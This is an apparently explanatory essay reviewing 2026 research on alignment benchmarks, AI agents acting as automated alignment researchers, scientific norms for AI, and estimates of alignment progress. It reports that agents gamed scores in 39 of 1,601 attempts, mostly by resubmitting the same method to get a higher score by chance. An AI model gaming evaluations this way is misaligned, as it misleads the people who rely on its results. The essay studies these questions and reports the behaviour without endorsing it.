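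Later studies of other safety benchmarks have found weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used measure of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores across 21 models. Adding 19 newer models changed the figure to −0.16, though the uncertainty range still included −0.45. These benchmarks measure different behaviours from MT-Bench, so the results don't refute the earlier study, but they make it unsafe to assume that safety scores in general just measure capability.

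Low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did not. The paper doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as deception may have several dimensions. In that case, the question of whether one model is less deceptive than another may have no answer until someone says which kinds of deception matter and how much.

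### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Researchers can give an AI system a set of benchmarks and ask it to find ways to improve the scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received its scores. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any benchmark data, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the small model's general abilities.

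The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 80% therefore scores 0.5. The team used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores by taking their geometric mean. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 give 0.17, compared with an ordinary average of 0.34. A method that brings no improvement on one benchmark gets an overall score of 0, so a good result on one benchmark can't easily make up for a poor result on another.

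The top-scoring methods also reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the automated audits, which put a model through difficult conversations. These checks matter because gains from training on a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If chance typically shifts a score by 2 points, the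 best of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it really is.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on the audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

Chen and colleagues judged the methods by their usefulness for a stated task. The agents made real progress by this standard, which doesn't require anyone to know why a method works. But the standard misses failures that no benchmark covers, and a rare danger may have little effect on a score even if a benchmark covers it. The team also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a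 higher score by chance.

The study deliberately avoided research that people find hard to evaluate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. People and AI reviewers might both miss a systematic error, and each new result that shares the error would seem to support the others. Developers could then become more confident in a system without making it any safer.

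### Automated researchers with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, without a score to optimize, and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it learned from. The study tested AI research in general, although control over personas also matters for alignment.

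The agents again ran on Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses but gave them up after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal would. One of the human authors called this "a huge leap". The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This made the claims more likely to be true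 but less informative, so it did little to answer the original questions.

The reviewers applied several criteria, as a pluralist would, scoring quality, clarity, significance and originality before giving an overall verdict. A correct and useful result could score poorly by this standard if it is unoriginal or badly written. The authors found a few minor results interesting, which an overall score of 2 doesn't show. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, blind review is not obviously better. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

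The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. In Chen and colleagues' study, people had already defined success and built a way to measure it, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves when they had answered the question. The second study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail at this, but it shows that high benchmark scores are poor evidence that agents can judge when they have answered a question.

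### Norms for AI in science

Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, propose standards for research of this kind, based partly on Kuhn's values. By "alignment" they mean making AI systems serve the aims of science, and they set this apart from debates about superintelligence. They want AI systems to meet five norms:

- Traceability: people can follow a conclusion back to the evidence for it.
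- Coherence: results fit together and fit existing knowledge, or the system points out the conflict.
- Verifiability: people can check the results against nature and earlier findings.
- Calibration: the system is as confident as the evidence warrants.
- Intelligibility: scientists can question the results and reason with them.

These norms describe the failed papers better than one overall score does. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied code that reproduced every result, so their work was traceable and fairly easy to verify. But one agent drew far too strong a conclusion from a few tests, and both agents wrote so densely that the reviewers struggled to tell what mattered. In the benchmark study, agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its score, which made the work more traceable. But describing a method doesn't explain why it works, so the results were less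 intelligible.

Thais and colleagues regard understanding as the aim of science. They think AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, leaves the main scientific work undone because it doesn't show why proteins fold as they do. Thais and colleagues limit this claim to fundamental science. Alignment also has a practical goal, and a training method that reliably prevented deception would be valuable even if nobody understood it. Understanding matters in alignment chiefly for the reason Gao gives, which is that it helps people foresee when a method will stop working.

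They also warn about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Some AI systems, for example, now write papers aimed at conference acceptance. The five norms are harder to exploit than a single score, but they don't measure how close a result is to the truth. Conceptual arguments lack verifiability, and they can be coherent and easy to follow but still wrong.

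### Ten per cent of what?

In a 2026 forum post, an alignment researcher guessed that the field has done about 10% to 20% of the work needed to align a superintelligent system. The post starts from a difficulty scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics to "impossible". The author estimates, largely with the help of language models, how many person-years each took, and surveys recent progress in alignment. The author's estimate for alignment so far is between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000.

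The share that these 10,000 person-years represent depends almost entirely on the total:

| If the whole task is as large as | Total person-years | Share done |
|---|---|---|
| making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | 33–67% |
| rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | about 0.3% |
| the author's 10–20% would imply | 50,000–100,000 | 10–20% |

Nobody knows the total for alignment, because nobody has finished the task or listed everything it involves. The calculation also treats effort as progress. If success needs an idea that no one has had yet, most of the work so far may contribute very little. The author finds this possibility unlikely, because safety in most fields comes from adding many precautions and fixing many faults. The analogy is reasonable, but it is itself a conceptual argument that nobody can test yet.

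A percentage also assumes that progress on each part can be added together. Suppose a safe system needs ten protections and researchers have developed nine. They are 90% done if we count protections, but if the tenth is essential, the system is still unsafe. Multiplying the protections' scores, as in the benchmark study, would give 0 because the missing one scores 0.

Researchers can still say that the field has advanced. As with Niiniluoto's comparisons of theories, they can say that having a method that reduces deception in today's models is better than having none, without knowing how much remains to be done.

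### Promise and achievement

Some alignment programmes have produced few results that anyone can check, yet their supporters think they offer the best hope of success. Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, since scientists can have good reason to work on an idea they don't believe. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops this distinction. It holds that an idea is worth pursuing if its expected virtues, such as explanatory power and agreement with observation, are large enough to justify the resources needed to pursue it.

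Suppose two programmes cost the same. The first has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of progress, and the second has an 80% chance of producing 5. The expected gains are 5 and 4 units, so it is reasonable to prefer the first. If the first fails and the second succeeds, the first has made no progress towards its goal and the second has made 5 units. Funding the first was still sensible, but its supporters can't count the 5 expected units as an achievement. In practice nobody has such numbers, and Duerr and Fischer expect competent scientists to weigh the virtues by judgement.

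Sometimes a programme is worth pursuing because any outcome would be informative. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it detected the particle. Experiments on supervising AI systems through debate may be similar. If debate helps weaker judges find errors, researchers can use it to evaluate other work, including conceptual arguments. If even the best versions don't help much, researchers will know not to rely on it. Carlsmith thinks experimental research is especially valuable because it can improve people's ability to judge the research they can't test.

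Duerr and Fischer require scientists to weigh virtues in a way that fits their judgements about other cases, especially well-established ones. Physicists can compare a new theory with many earlier ones whose successes and failures they know. Alignment is a young field with few agreed successes, and no one has seen a method succeed or fail on a superintelligent system.
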